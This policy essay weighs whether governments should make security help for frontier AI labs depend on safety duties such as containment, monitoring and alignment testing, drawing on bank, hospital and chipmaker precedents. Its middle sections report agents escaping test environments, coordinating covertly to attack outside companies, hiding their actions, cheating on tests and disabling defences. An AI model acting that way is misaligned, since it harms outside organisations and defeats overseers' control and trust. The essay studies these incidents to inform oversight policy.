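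But the government has also used other means to put pressure on labs. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. With such powers, the government keeps considerable power over a lab even after a secure site opens. The timing argument therefore matters most for duties that officials cannot impose in other ways, which probably include alignment spending.

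Bargaining early also has a drawback, because officials know least at the start about what to ask for. An early agreement could therefore require procedures, such as an outside audit, and give the government a right to revise the details later. Part of the opportunity may already have passed, since NSPM-11's deadline for forming security partnerships with labs was 3 October.

### How close existing proposals come

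Stix and colleagues come closest to proposing an explicit exchange. They suggest that labs could work with officials on evaluations and oversight, and let the government see more of their internal AI systems, in return for energy and better security. The help might include physical protection for data centres, threat assessment teams, priority response after an attack, and faster permits.

They also recommend that a lab test each system for scheming before using it internally, and that an independent board decide whether to allow that use. For the most sensitive systems, government officials could sit on the board, and in high-stakes cases agencies could veto some decisions. But Stix and colleagues address these recommendations to companies and treat the exchange with government as a side issue. They present the exchange as an opportunity for both sides, and do not say that a government should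 refuse to protect a lab that declines it. Nor do they make whistleblower protection or alignment spending a condition of that protection.

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out much fuller safety duties for a different situation, in which the US government runs a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. She proposes seven features:

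- Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a capability on a danger list. They also have a protected channel for dissent.
- Technical staff can halt a training run immediately, and longer halts need approval from more senior people.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or blocks the training and internal use of the largest models.
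- Auditors check that the project follows its safety rules, while a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
- Analysts follow rival countries' progress and plan for crises such as the theft of weights.
- Researchers develop ways to verify compliance with international limits on AI.
- The board sets limits on how much of the project's research AI systems may do.

Hastings-Woodhouse models the dissent channel on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical disagreements. Employees could appeal, and those who wanted to stay anonymous could have someone else represent them.

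She accepts that these rules would slow the project. Before each new stage, its technical teams would need a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. Nobody can yet write a full one for models much more capable than today's, so she expects pauses would be necessary. Her proposal does not address whether the government should create such a project, and it sets no terms for aid to private labs. It would be easiest to apply to Nevo's government-owned training sites, where officials would already control the premises.

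CSET wants both the help and the safety measures but does not make one depend on the other. The government would share threat intelligence and security expertise with labs, and the NSA and CAISI would explore how to help labs reach the highest levels of security. Congress could require labs to disclose how they intend their models to behave and how they manage risk, and could protect whistleblowers. CSET favors helping because the government is better suited than companies to some of this work. Someone who agrees might see no need to attach conditions to the help. Fist and colleagues also list the two separately. Their recommendations include testing weight security in a government facility and legislating for transparency and whistleblower protection.

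### What lab employees have asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Fist and colleagues put the number at over 1,300 by August. The signatories wrote that society may need to buy time to "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*), but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

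The statement is good evidence that many people inside the labs want the government involved and do not trust competition to leave enough time for safety. It is much weaker evidence for putting conditions on security support. The signatories do not ask for subsidies, with or without conditions, or for an immediate pause. The blogger thezvi, who strongly endorses the statement, reads it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use. The signatories also chose to sign, so they may not represent their colleagues, and they do not speak for the companies that would have to accept the terms. Fist and colleagues point out that the statement gives no specific justification for its claims about the risks.

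### Whether a law would do the work better

A law would apply even to labs that want no help, and it would carry stronger penalties. In the legislative model that Mitch and colleagues sketch for security rules, regulators could impose escalating penalties and suspend a company's operations, whereas the heaviest penalty in their purchasing model is withdrawing the company's authorisation for federal use. Anyone who thinks safety duties are important enough to impose should apparently want them to apply to every lab.

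This objection is largely right where such a law is available. Several states have passed safety laws, and OpenAI has called for a federal framework that builds on them. But Congress has not passed one, while agencies can negotiate support agreements under powers they already have. If officials wait for Congress, they may provide the support before any safety terms are attached. They could instead write safety terms that lapse when a federal law takes over the same duties, and use the experience to help draft that law.

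Secrecy is a further reason for conditions, and would remain one even after a law had passed. A general law on public disclosure may work poorly for a classified data centre, because the lab might have to withhold much of what the law requires it to publish. The agency that agrees to guard the site knows what the public will no longer see, and can provide for cleared inspectors or a dissent channel in the same agreement.

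Conditions still have two drawbacks that a law avoids. Labs might cite their safety terms as proof that regulation is unnecessary. The Next Web offers a similar reading of the voluntary testing programme, as a way for companies to show cooperation and keep their freedom. Careful labs might also accept the terms while careless ones refused and moved faster. Fist and colleagues say good policy should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies, but optional safety terms could do so.

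In his paper, Belfield suggests that governments could gain more leverage by letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if the companies submit to oversight. A lab can train a frontier model without government guards but not without chips, so very few could refuse. That would make the condition close to a licence, however, and it would probably meet much the same political resistance as a law.

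## The case for conditions only where a safety failure is also a security failure

A government could take a middle course and ask a lab to take on only the safety duties its protected models need in order to be secure. Nobody appears to have proposed this as a rule for public support, but security specialists already accept much of the reasoning behind it. Gekker and colleagues, whose advice on partnerships covers only security, define AI security broadly enough to include containing malicious AI agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

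### When the attacker is already inside

Fences, vetting and attack tests are mostly designed for human attackers. A spy has to get into the building or the network, and an employee who steals files risks prison. But a lab gives its AI agents access so that they can work, and the threat of prosecution does not deter them.

Gekker and colleagues argue that AI agents combine the difficulties of insider and outsider threats. They have an employee's broad access to internal systems and can act, like outside hackers, on a scale that overwhelms methods designed for watching a few trusted people. They can coordinate with copies of themselves, although they can't physically enter a secure area. A spy service that manipulated an agent would gain an accomplice inside the network, and might not need to stay in contact with it. The researchers also cite work in which agents given harmless tasks disabled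 security defences when they met an obstacle, without any malicious instruction.

This suggests an overlap test for each proposed duty. A duty belongs in the agreement if neglecting it would leave the protected models or systems open to theft, tampering or unauthorised access even when every other protection works. Officials should leave all other duties to general law or to the lab.

In the earlier example, a security measure lowers the chance of theft from 10% to 4%. If the lab's own agents separately have a 5% chance of letting the weights out, the measure lowers the combined chance from 14.5% to 8.8%, more than twice the 4% the government thought it was buying. Containing the agents so that their part falls to 1% would lower the combined chance to about 5%. If a theft costs $100 billion, containment prevents about $3.8 billion of expected losses. The 5% is invented, though, and no lab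 appears to have reported that an agent took its weights, so the real gain could be much smaller.

The experts behind the agenda ranked work on these risks fairly high. Research on how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them came fifth for cost-effectiveness, though it missed the top ten for importance. Rules on what agents have permission to do came third for importance, and public-private partnerships came sixth. The chapter on AI systems attacking their hosts mainly concerns agents directed by a human or another AI system. According to the chapter, though, most of the work would also help if a model began to attack by itself. Some of the agenda's authors have commercial interests, so evidence from outside the agenda would be useful.

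### What labs' own agents did in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, as The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reports. About a week later it said its models had targeted three more companies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models under test had gained unauthorised access to unnamed organisations. It disclosed a fourth on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

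OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

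The Greek news site Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* also reports that OpenAI had accidentally set the agents an impossible task. Many agents wrote in their messages that the attack was outside the scope of the test, but with few exceptions they took part anyway. In many cases they tried to hide what they were doing.

No outsider directed the attack, so staff vetting and better defences against spies would not have prevented it. But much of this evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, in which the lab asks agents to break into things, so it may be a weaker guide to how agents behave in ordinary work. Two findings suggest a wider problem. OpenAI reported cheating on tests unrelated to hacking, including one involving a protein database. And in May, METR had already documented 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents deliberately acted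 against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those agents had escaped test environments or covered their tracks. We can't calculate a rate from this count without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out without trouble.

OpenAI then slowed its own work. On 18 August it announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. During the two-week pause, it hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a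 public chatbot.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks but said the decision was independent of any security incident, according to the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Therefore, only OpenAI's pauses show a lab treating its agents' behaviour as a security problem.

### Duties that pass the test

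Containment meets this test most easily, because an agent that can reach the internet without permission may be able to send files there. OpenAI now favours training frontier models without live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to escape, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Government testers could run the same trial at a site they help to protect. This partly answers the worry that security agencies cannot judge safety duties, since an escape reveals a fault in the defences whatever the agent's reasons.

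Monitoring meets this test because containment can fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI's new system inspects a model's internal activity and refers anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is enough to tempt a lab to cut back once public attention fades, and a condition would make cutting back harder.

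The same reasoning supports requiring labs to report agents' escapes to the agency that guards their sites, because the agency cannot help close a security hole it does not know about. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring, and company officials learned of it weeks before the story broke but kept it quiet.

Tests for unauthorised action also belong in this group. A tester can give an agent a task that it cannot finish within its permissions and see whether it stops or finds a way around them. The lab needs the result to decide how strong its containment must be. It should repeat the test for each new model, because containment that works for one model may fail for a more capable one.

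### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September OpenAI went further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the structured arguments that Hastings-Woodhouse also wants, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

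OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment, monitoring and tamper-proof records of what agents did, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes the management rules. Several senior leaders would review the safety case for a training run, and any one of them could veto it. Those in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody confirmed an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

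This statement is the best evidence that a leading lab considers such duties workable. It is weaker evidence for making them conditions of public support, which the guidelines do not discuss. The guidelines also do not cover the company's internal use of a finished model, where agents get much wider access.

An agreement on security support could use safety cases with a narrower objective. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its sample objective is that the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people be no more than one in ten million. Officials could replace it with a cap on the chance that an agent exceeds its permitted access at the protected site. The scope would be one model at one site, so a more capable model would need a new case.

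Buhl and colleagues report that critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work. Two years later, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate over their use in frontier AI "nascent". Officials would therefore be unwise to accept a safety case instead of trying to get an agent out of containment themselves.

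### Duties on the line

It is less clear whether the conditions should cover alignment testing before a lab uses a model internally. While a model is in training, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it cannot yet fully trust the model's alignment. When employees start to use the model for real work, they have to give it access to code and other systems, so the lab has to rely on alignment for some of the protection that isolation provided before. This is a reason to include the tests.

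Alignment covers far more than security. A model that flatters its users, for example, is misaligned but doesn't put its weights at risk. Sensible conditions would require tests for sabotage, concealment and attempts to evade oversight, and leave the rest of alignment to the lab. OpenAI draws a similar line in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to models in internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise from circumventing oversight.

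The overlap test supports a protected route for staff to tell the agency guarding the lab that AI agents have escaped and that managers have told nobody, because the agency needs that information. An engineer who thinks a product launch is reckless may be right, but silencing that engineer does not make theft from the site easier, so whistleblower law would have to cover that kind of report.

### Duties that fail the test

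Limits on public release would not qualify as conditions, because customers who misuse a released model do not weaken the defences around its weights. In September, besides pausing training, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose tests had shown more deception and a tendency to push ahead without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI described this as a separate case from the paused models. If OpenAI used Astra internally, the same test results would matter for security, but the duty would then be to restrict the model's access inside the lab.

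OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already distinguishes between development and release. A model that reaches its "High" danger threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, regardless of release plans.

Requiring a lab to spend a minimum share on alignment research also fails this test, since the lab could spend the money and still leave its agents uncontained. Some of that research may be essential to future monitoring. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found its models become harder to monitor as their capabilities grow. But a condition that requires monitoring to keep working gives the lab a reason to fund whatever research that takes.

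### Whether containment alone would be enough

Someone who wants the conditions limited to security could keep the containment duties and drop the alignment conditions. They could argue that an agent's aims do not matter if it cannot escape, and that officials would then not have to judge those aims. OpenAI's heavy reliance on containment during training gives this argument some support.

The incidents of 2026 are evidence against relying on containment alone. OpenAI had already tightened its controls after July when an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions in September. In its November account, the company concludes from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely only on sandboxing, the practice of running an agent in a sealed environment, to contain highly capable models. OpenAI has some interest in presenting its safeguards as many-layered, but it drew this conclusion from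 an embarrassing failure of its own. An agent in everyday use also works inside the barrier by design, and it could sabotage work that it has permission to edit.

Monitoring may depend on models like those it watches. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators of the July attack relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because reading the records by hand was "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. If monitoring does depend on such models, some evidence that they are aligned is part of what makes it reliable.

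### Whether officials would draw the line too narrowly

People who want broad safety conditions worry, conversely, that whoever applies the test will count only failures that look like break-ins. The White House's testing framework gives them some grounds for this. It evaluates the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, and the administration does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The Standard reports that the framework will apply only to models that their developers tightly control. Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy, partly because what officials learn about cyber capabilities could be strategically valuable. If officials applied an overlap test the same way, it could shrink to a list of network rules without outsiders knowing.

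Part of the remedy is to name the duties in the agreement and publish them, even if test results stay secret. The agreement should also count tampering as a breach. Gekker and colleagues rank a strategy to deter "theft or sabotage" by hostile states highest for importance, and an AI agent that plants flaws in a later model does the same kind of damage as a foreign saboteur.

A vague test could also expand to cover everything, because almost any fault in a model might one day contribute to a breach. Officials could guard against this by requiring anyone who proposes a duty to describe a specific breach it would prevent or reveal.

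Even a well-drafted test would not cover some dangers. In proposals that InfoCom describes, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. That could happen without a theft or an intrusion, so a defender of the middle position has to leave that danger to legislation.

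## Whether labs would accept the conditions and act differently

A safety condition achieves nothing if the lab turns down the deal, and very little if the lab accepts it but carries on as before. A refusal also leaves the lab's model weights as exposed as they were. A government that attaches conditions therefore risks some security in the hope of gaining some safety, and it needs to know roughly when that risk is worth taking.

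### When conditions beat unconditional help

Suppose a government is deciding whether to attach a safety condition to its help for one lab. Four quantities matter:

- *V* is the public value of securing the lab, after subtracting what the help costs.
- *G* is the public value of the safety conduct that the condition requires.
- *a* is the share of that conduct that is additional, meaning that the lab would not have done it otherwise.
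- *p* is the chance that the lab accepts.

Unconditional help is worth *V*. Conditional help is worth *V + aG* if the lab accepts and nothing if it refuses, so its expected value is *p(V + aG)*, where *p* is the probability that the lab accepts. Conditions therefore do better only if *p > V/(V + aG)*. Only the share *a* of *G* counts, because the lab would do the rest with or without a deal.

Take *V* = 10, *G* = 5 and *a* = 0.4. If the lab accepts, the public gets 10 + 2 = 12, so conditions pay off only if the chance of acceptance is above 10/12, or about 83%. At a 90% chance, conditional help is worth 10.8 on average, slightly more than unconditional help. At 75% it is worth 9, slightly less. The required chance depends heavily on how much of the conduct is additional:

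| Additional share (*a*) | Extra safety value (*aG*) | Acceptance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 71% |

Labs will most readily accept conditions they already meet, but those conditions would change their behavior the least. OpenAI, for example, has published its own guidelines on containing and monitoring AI agents during training, and would probably accept a condition that repeated them. A lab with weaker controls would have to change more and might well refuse.

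This pattern makes conditions look worse than averages suggest. Suppose a careful lab is certain to accept, but only 0.1 of the required conduct is additional, while a careless lab has a 50% chance of accepting, and 0.8 is additional. Conditional help is worth 10.5 for the careful lab and 7 for the careless one. The total is 17.5, compared with 20 for unconditional help to both.

But a refusal may do less damage than the model assumes. Gekker and colleagues think labs can reach SL4 with private money, so a lab that refuses help will probably still buy some protection. If that protection is worth half of *V*, the required chance of acceptance in the main example falls from 83% to about 71%. If enforcement is weak and a lab that accepts delivers only half of the additional conduct, the required chance rises to about 91%.

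Nobody has measured *p* or *a* for any AI lab. Measuring *a* is particularly hard for research spending, because a lab can relabel work it had already planned.

### Why a lab might call the government's bluff

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but whether a lab accepts depends on what it expects officials to do if it refuses. After a refusal, officials can withhold protection, which is worth nothing to the public, or protect the lab anyway, which is worth 10. They do better to protect it. A lab that expects this can turn down the duty and still get the protection, so *p* falls towards zero.

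Game theorists call a threat credible only if the person making it would want to carry it out when the time came. A government's threat to leave a lab unprotected is not credible unless the government considers something besides the value of protecting that lab.

Even a small doubt about officials' resolve can lead a lab to refuse the conditions. In the earlier example, a lab that is paid the full $2 billion for its security measure gains $600 million, or $100 million if it also takes on the safety duty. Let *h* be the chance that officials help anyway after a refusal. Refusing is then worth *h* × $600 million to the lab, so it accepts only if *h* is below one in six. A lab that sees a one-in-five chance of officials giving in would do better to refuse.

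The threat to withhold security support becomes less believable as the danger of theft grows, because officials then have more to lose by carrying it out. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on their present path seem unlikely to reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research to a worrying degree. A lab's negotiators will know that an official who believes this will be reluctant to spend a year arguing over an alignment clause.

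### What could make a refusal stick

Congress could forbid agencies to help a lab that rejects the terms. Officials who wanted to give in would then need a new law, so the lab would have less reason to hold out. But officials would also be unable to help if they learned that a foreign state was about to steal the lab's weights. Congress could add an exemption for emergencies, though a lab might then reject the terms and wait for an emergency.

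Officials could also put conditions on only part of the help, such as by warning every lab about specific plots but withholding money and access to secure sites from labs that refuse the conditions. If the part they withhold is worth 3 to the public instead of 10, a refusal does much less harm. For the same safety duty, the required chance of acceptance falls to 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. But the smaller offer is also worth less to the lab, so the duty may have to shrink too.

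A temporary refusal to help is easier to believe than a permanent one. If the 10 units of security value arrive evenly over five years, withholding help for a year loses 2 units, which equals the value of the extra safety conduct. Officials who were confident that the lab would accept the conditions within a few months would therefore have reason to wait. The even spread is a simplification, and a year's delay would lose more value if the lab's models were improving quickly at the time.

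Limited capacity also makes it easier for the government to turn a lab away. If three labs want its only secure site, it can refuse one and protect another, so the public may lose little. When a programme has room for every lab, turning one away doesn't free a place that another lab needs.

A government might also hold firm to protect its reputation, since other labs will notice if it gives in. This works poorly with so few labs. Refusing one lab loses the government 10, and each other lab that accepts its terms as a result gains it 2. The Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models has agreements with five companies, so refusing one could influence four others and gain at most 8. The government would need to influence more than five other labs to come out ahead. If the agreements came up for renewal every few years, a refusal now might also win concessions in later rounds, which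 would make refusing more worthwhile.

### What labs can pay for, and what they can't buy

In late September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Nevo, in an essay for IFP, estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. If one lab's share came to $30 billion over five years, it would pay $6 billion a year, or about 9% of either company's reported revenue.

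Neither revenue figure comes from audited accounts, and annualised figures assume that recent sales will continue. Labs also spend enormous sums on computing power, so their revenue is not spare cash. But companies with sales on this scale can borrow the money or raise it from investors. A subsidy of a few billion dollars would probably not persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to do anything they strongly disliked, though it might persuade a smaller developer.

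SL5 also slows research, which funding doesn't fix. Thiergart and colleagues want a "productivity-optimised" security standard, one that protects the models while hindering researchers as little as possible. If agencies could show labs how to do that, labs might value the know-how more than a grant.

Only a state can give labs help such as classified warnings and counterintelligence, which seems to give the government more leverage, but a lab may not want this help very much. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a hidden flaw in a company's systems to exploit in wartime, which doesn't reduce the company's peacetime profits. Protection against this is worth a great deal to the country but little to the company, so the company has little reason to accept an expensive duty in exchange. This gap between private and public losses is the main reason for offering public help,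 but it also weakens the government's bargaining position.

Officials would also find warnings about threats the hardest kind of help to withhold. An intelligence agency that learned of a plot to steal a model's weights would not keep quiet just because the lab had rejected an audit.

Officials would have more leverage if they attached conditions to support that labs value highly and that could be withheld without much harm to the public. Clearances are one candidate. Gekker and colleagues point out that a company without suitable vetting can't bid for classified contracts, so a clearance brings business as well as protection.

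Predictable treatment of new models is another benefit the government could offer, since the administration has already pushed Anthropic into suspending two models and OpenAI into delaying one. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), such episodes slow companies down and make each release more expensive. A promise of a quick decision would cost the public little and could be worth a lot to a lab. But it is not security support, and requiring labs to accept safety duties in exchange for prompt review would come close to licensing them.

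### Banks that left the bailout early

The American bank rescue of 2008 is a good test of how rich companies respond to conditions they dislike. Congress authorised $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and the Treasury used part of it to buy shares in banks. Companies that took the aid had to align their executives' pay with the public interest, as a member of the programme's oversight panel recalled at a US Senate hearing. The panel told Congress that the restrictions generally reflected the idea that a company taking taxpayers' money must change how it pays its executives.

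Congress tightened the terms after banks had taken the money. DeVaro and Fung (2011) illustrate the conduct that came under attack with the insurer AIG, which paid a reported $450 million in bonuses and other payments despite a $61.7 billion quarterly loss and a bailout of more than $170 billion. They note that the stimulus act of 2009 significantly expanded the pay restrictions. The act limited bonuses for the highest-paid staff to restricted shares worth no more than a third of total pay, but it also made it easier for banks to repay the money and escape the limits.

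Most banks accepted the terms anyway. A study publicised by Boston College examined 263 listed banks that the government had approved for the money. Thirty-five of them (13%) turned it down, and banks with higher chief executive pay were more likely to do so. The banks that refused fared just as well as those that accepted. More executives left the banks that accepted, but those banks' performance did not suffer. Carter, one of the researchers, suggests that the programme was better designed than bankers claimed, since the pay limits may have kept out banks that didn't need the money.

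*Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) examined which banks repaid their TARP money early, in 2009. Banks that had paid their chief executives highly in 2008 were significantly more likely to do so, as were larger banks, banks with stronger capital and fewer troubled loans, and banks that had raised private money in 2009. The banks differed in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the pay limits. Strong banks tend to pay well and can also repay more easily, and a statistical adjustment may not fully separate the two. However, bankers often gave the limits as a reason for leaving the program, and the government's own auditor found the same motive.

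In November 2009 the Federal Reserve told the remaining large banks that they could repay once they had issued $1 of new shares for every $2 they returned. The auditor found that regulators relaxed this rule within weeks, according to HousingWire's *Inspector general regulators let banks exit TARP too early*. The auditor's explanation was that the government wanted to reduce its stakes in banks, and the banks wanted to escape the pay limits and the stigma of the bailout. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules* reports that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC benefited, and that regulators missed a chance to make them strengthen their finances.

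This should worry anyone who wants to attach alignment terms to security support. The rescue was meant to make banks safer, but a side condition on pay gave them a reason to leave before they were as strong as regulators had wanted. A lab that resented its safety duties might similarly leave a security programme early, and officials might lower the security standard so that it could leave in good standing.

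The banks' acceptance rate is a weaker guide to what labs would do. About 87% of the approved banks took the money, slightly more than the 83% that the worked example requires, but they were deciding during a financial panic. Pay limits also hit the executives who decide whether to accept, whereas a testing requirement falls on the company, so a lab's executives might resist it less. A healthy bank that declined did the public no harm, but a lab that declines because it feels able to manage alone could still lose its weights to a hostile state. Conditions that usefully discouraged strong banks could therefore discourage the labs that the government most needs to protect.

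### Medicare and the segregated hospitals

In 1966 the US government persuaded thousands of hospitals to desegregate as a condition of federal funding, which many in the South had resisted for years. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had banned racial discrimination by institutions that receive federal money. Medicare, the new federal health insurance for older people, was due to start on 1 July 1966, and the Johnson administration decided that it would not pay segregated hospitals. The Common Reader's *Of Medicine and Desegregation* calls this "perhaps the riskiest domestic policy initiative in the nation's history". If too many hospitals had refused, older patients would have had nowhere to use their new insurance.

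Voluntary compliance had not ended discrimination in hospitals. *Imposing Policy on Reluctant Actors* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2020) describes a 1965 survey that found 26 of 39 hospitals in Southern and border states still discriminated. The government then created an Office of Equal Health Opportunity, which trained hundreds of investigators to visit hospitals. They checked whether staff assigned patients to rooms and doctors without regard to race, and worked with local activists and Black hospital workers who knew what happened between visits.

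Hospitals changed quickly. In April 1966 the office estimated that only a quarter of Southern hospitals, with 11% of the region's beds, complied. By the end of June, hospitals with 92% of the country's beds complied, according to Almond, Chay and Greenstone (2006), in *Civil Rights, the War on Poverty, and Black-White Convergence in Infant Mortality*. By November the office had certified more than 7,000 hospitals, while 214 in the South had chosen to stay segregated and forgo federal money.

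The government did keep refusing to pay those 214 hospitals, and at least one of them eventually sought approval. Smith (2005), in *The Politics of Racial Disparities*, studied how hospitals desegregated in Jackson, Mississippi. Anderson and colleagues cite that study's contrast between the city's two private hospitals. St. Dominic complied quickly and began to receive Medicare payments in July 1966. Baptist held out until April 1969, when its board voted under intense financial pressure to seek approval.

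The government's threat was believable partly because Title VI was already law, so paying a segregated hospital would have been illegal. The payments continued every year, so a hospital that held out lost more each month. Officials could also do without any single hospital, especially where another one nearby had complied. The 214 holdouts were about 3% of the hospitals that had either joined or held out, whereas one refusal among five AI labs would be 20%. Hospitals also had few other sources of comparable money, while the largest labs have many.

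How much the hospitals really changed is less clear. The government dismantled the inspection office within a few months of the November count, and the office that took over relied mainly on complaints and carried out only 300 on-site reviews in 1971. A public-health official who had studied hospitals in Mississippi told a House subcommittee in 1973 that staff moved patients when they knew an inspector was coming, since "it is very simple to shift a bed on wheels". In 1972 government auditors reported that the campaign had virtually eliminated overt discrimination but that subtler forms persisted.

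This fits Mitch and colleagues' study of seven security regimes, which found that a regime needs clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, penalties, and leadership with enough capacity, and that it works less well if any of these is weak. Medicare kept its penalty and requirements after 1966 but lost much of its capacity to verify compliance.

Economists have also disagreed about whether the campaign saved lives. Almond and colleagues compared infant deaths in Mississippi counties before and after a local hospital won certification. They looked mainly at deaths between one month and one year of age, because hospitals could by then treat the pneumonia and gastroenteritis that caused many of them. Four years after certification, the death rate among Black infants of that age was 10.3 per 1,000 births lower. They estimate that desegregation saved 5,000 to 7,000 Black infants between 1965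 and 1975.

Anderson and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 403 counties in five Deep South states from 1959 to 1973 and found no benefit. Their main improvement was to adjust for anything that changed across all the counties in the same year, such as rising incomes or falling birth rates. They estimated that access to a certified hospital was associated with 1.22 more deaths per 1,000 births, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their 90% confidence interval excluded any reduction larger than 0.244 per 1,000, which is less than 3% of the 9 per 1,000 fall in the death rate between 1965 and 1973. When they added the same adjustment to the Mississippi analysis, its large effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

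Almond and colleagues had themselves noted in a footnote that their estimates became insignificant with the adjustment. They attributed this to the small variation in certification dates, which made it hard to separate the effect of certification from the effect of the year. Anderson and colleagues had more than twice as many late-certifying counties. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* later accepted a revised version of their discussion paper, *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals* (2020).

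The newer study is the stronger of the two on the effect of certification, but it has limits. By 1967, Black mothers in 335 of the 403 counties already had access to a certified hospital, so the comparison depends heavily on the minority of counties that gained access later. If the campaign also improved care at hospitals not yet certified, the adjustment for common changes would hide that benefit. The study covers only infants and where mothers gave birth, and patients of other ages may have benefited. It cites work that found a 35% fall in pneumonia deaths among older non-white people in the Mississippi Delta.

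The hospital campaign is the best evidence that a government can get reluctant institutions to sign quickly when it controls money they need, but it is much weaker evidence that signing produces the result the government wanted. Inspectors could see which patients were in which beds, and even that check failed once visits became rare. A lab that agreed to test for dangerous behaviour could run the tests, file the reports and largely ignore the results.

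### Chip factories and Intel's shares

The CHIPS Act of 2022 resembles a deal with AI labs more closely in one respect, since only a few companies can build the most advanced chips. It set aside $39 billion for factories. In February 2023 the Commerce Department published terms for companies that wanted more than $150 million. They had to submit a plan for giving construction and factory workers access to childcare, and to share part of any profit far above their forecasts, up to 75% of their grant.

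Ezra Klein, a columnist at the New York Times, made the best-known criticism that April. He called the approach "everything-bagel liberalism" and argued that governments weaken their projects by loading them with too many worthy goals. The Commerce Department argued that without childcare, companies would struggle to recruit enough workers, particularly women. That made the childcare requirement more a means of building factories than an unrelated good cause. Containing AI agents is similar, because it helps to protect a lab's weights.

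Chipmakers complained too. In March 2023 Mark Liu, the chairman of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, said that some of the conditions were unacceptable, but in November 2024 TSMC signed a final agreement for up to $6.6 billion. Labs would also have a strong reason to complain about their terms before signing, so officials can learn little from an early public complaint about whether a company will walk away.

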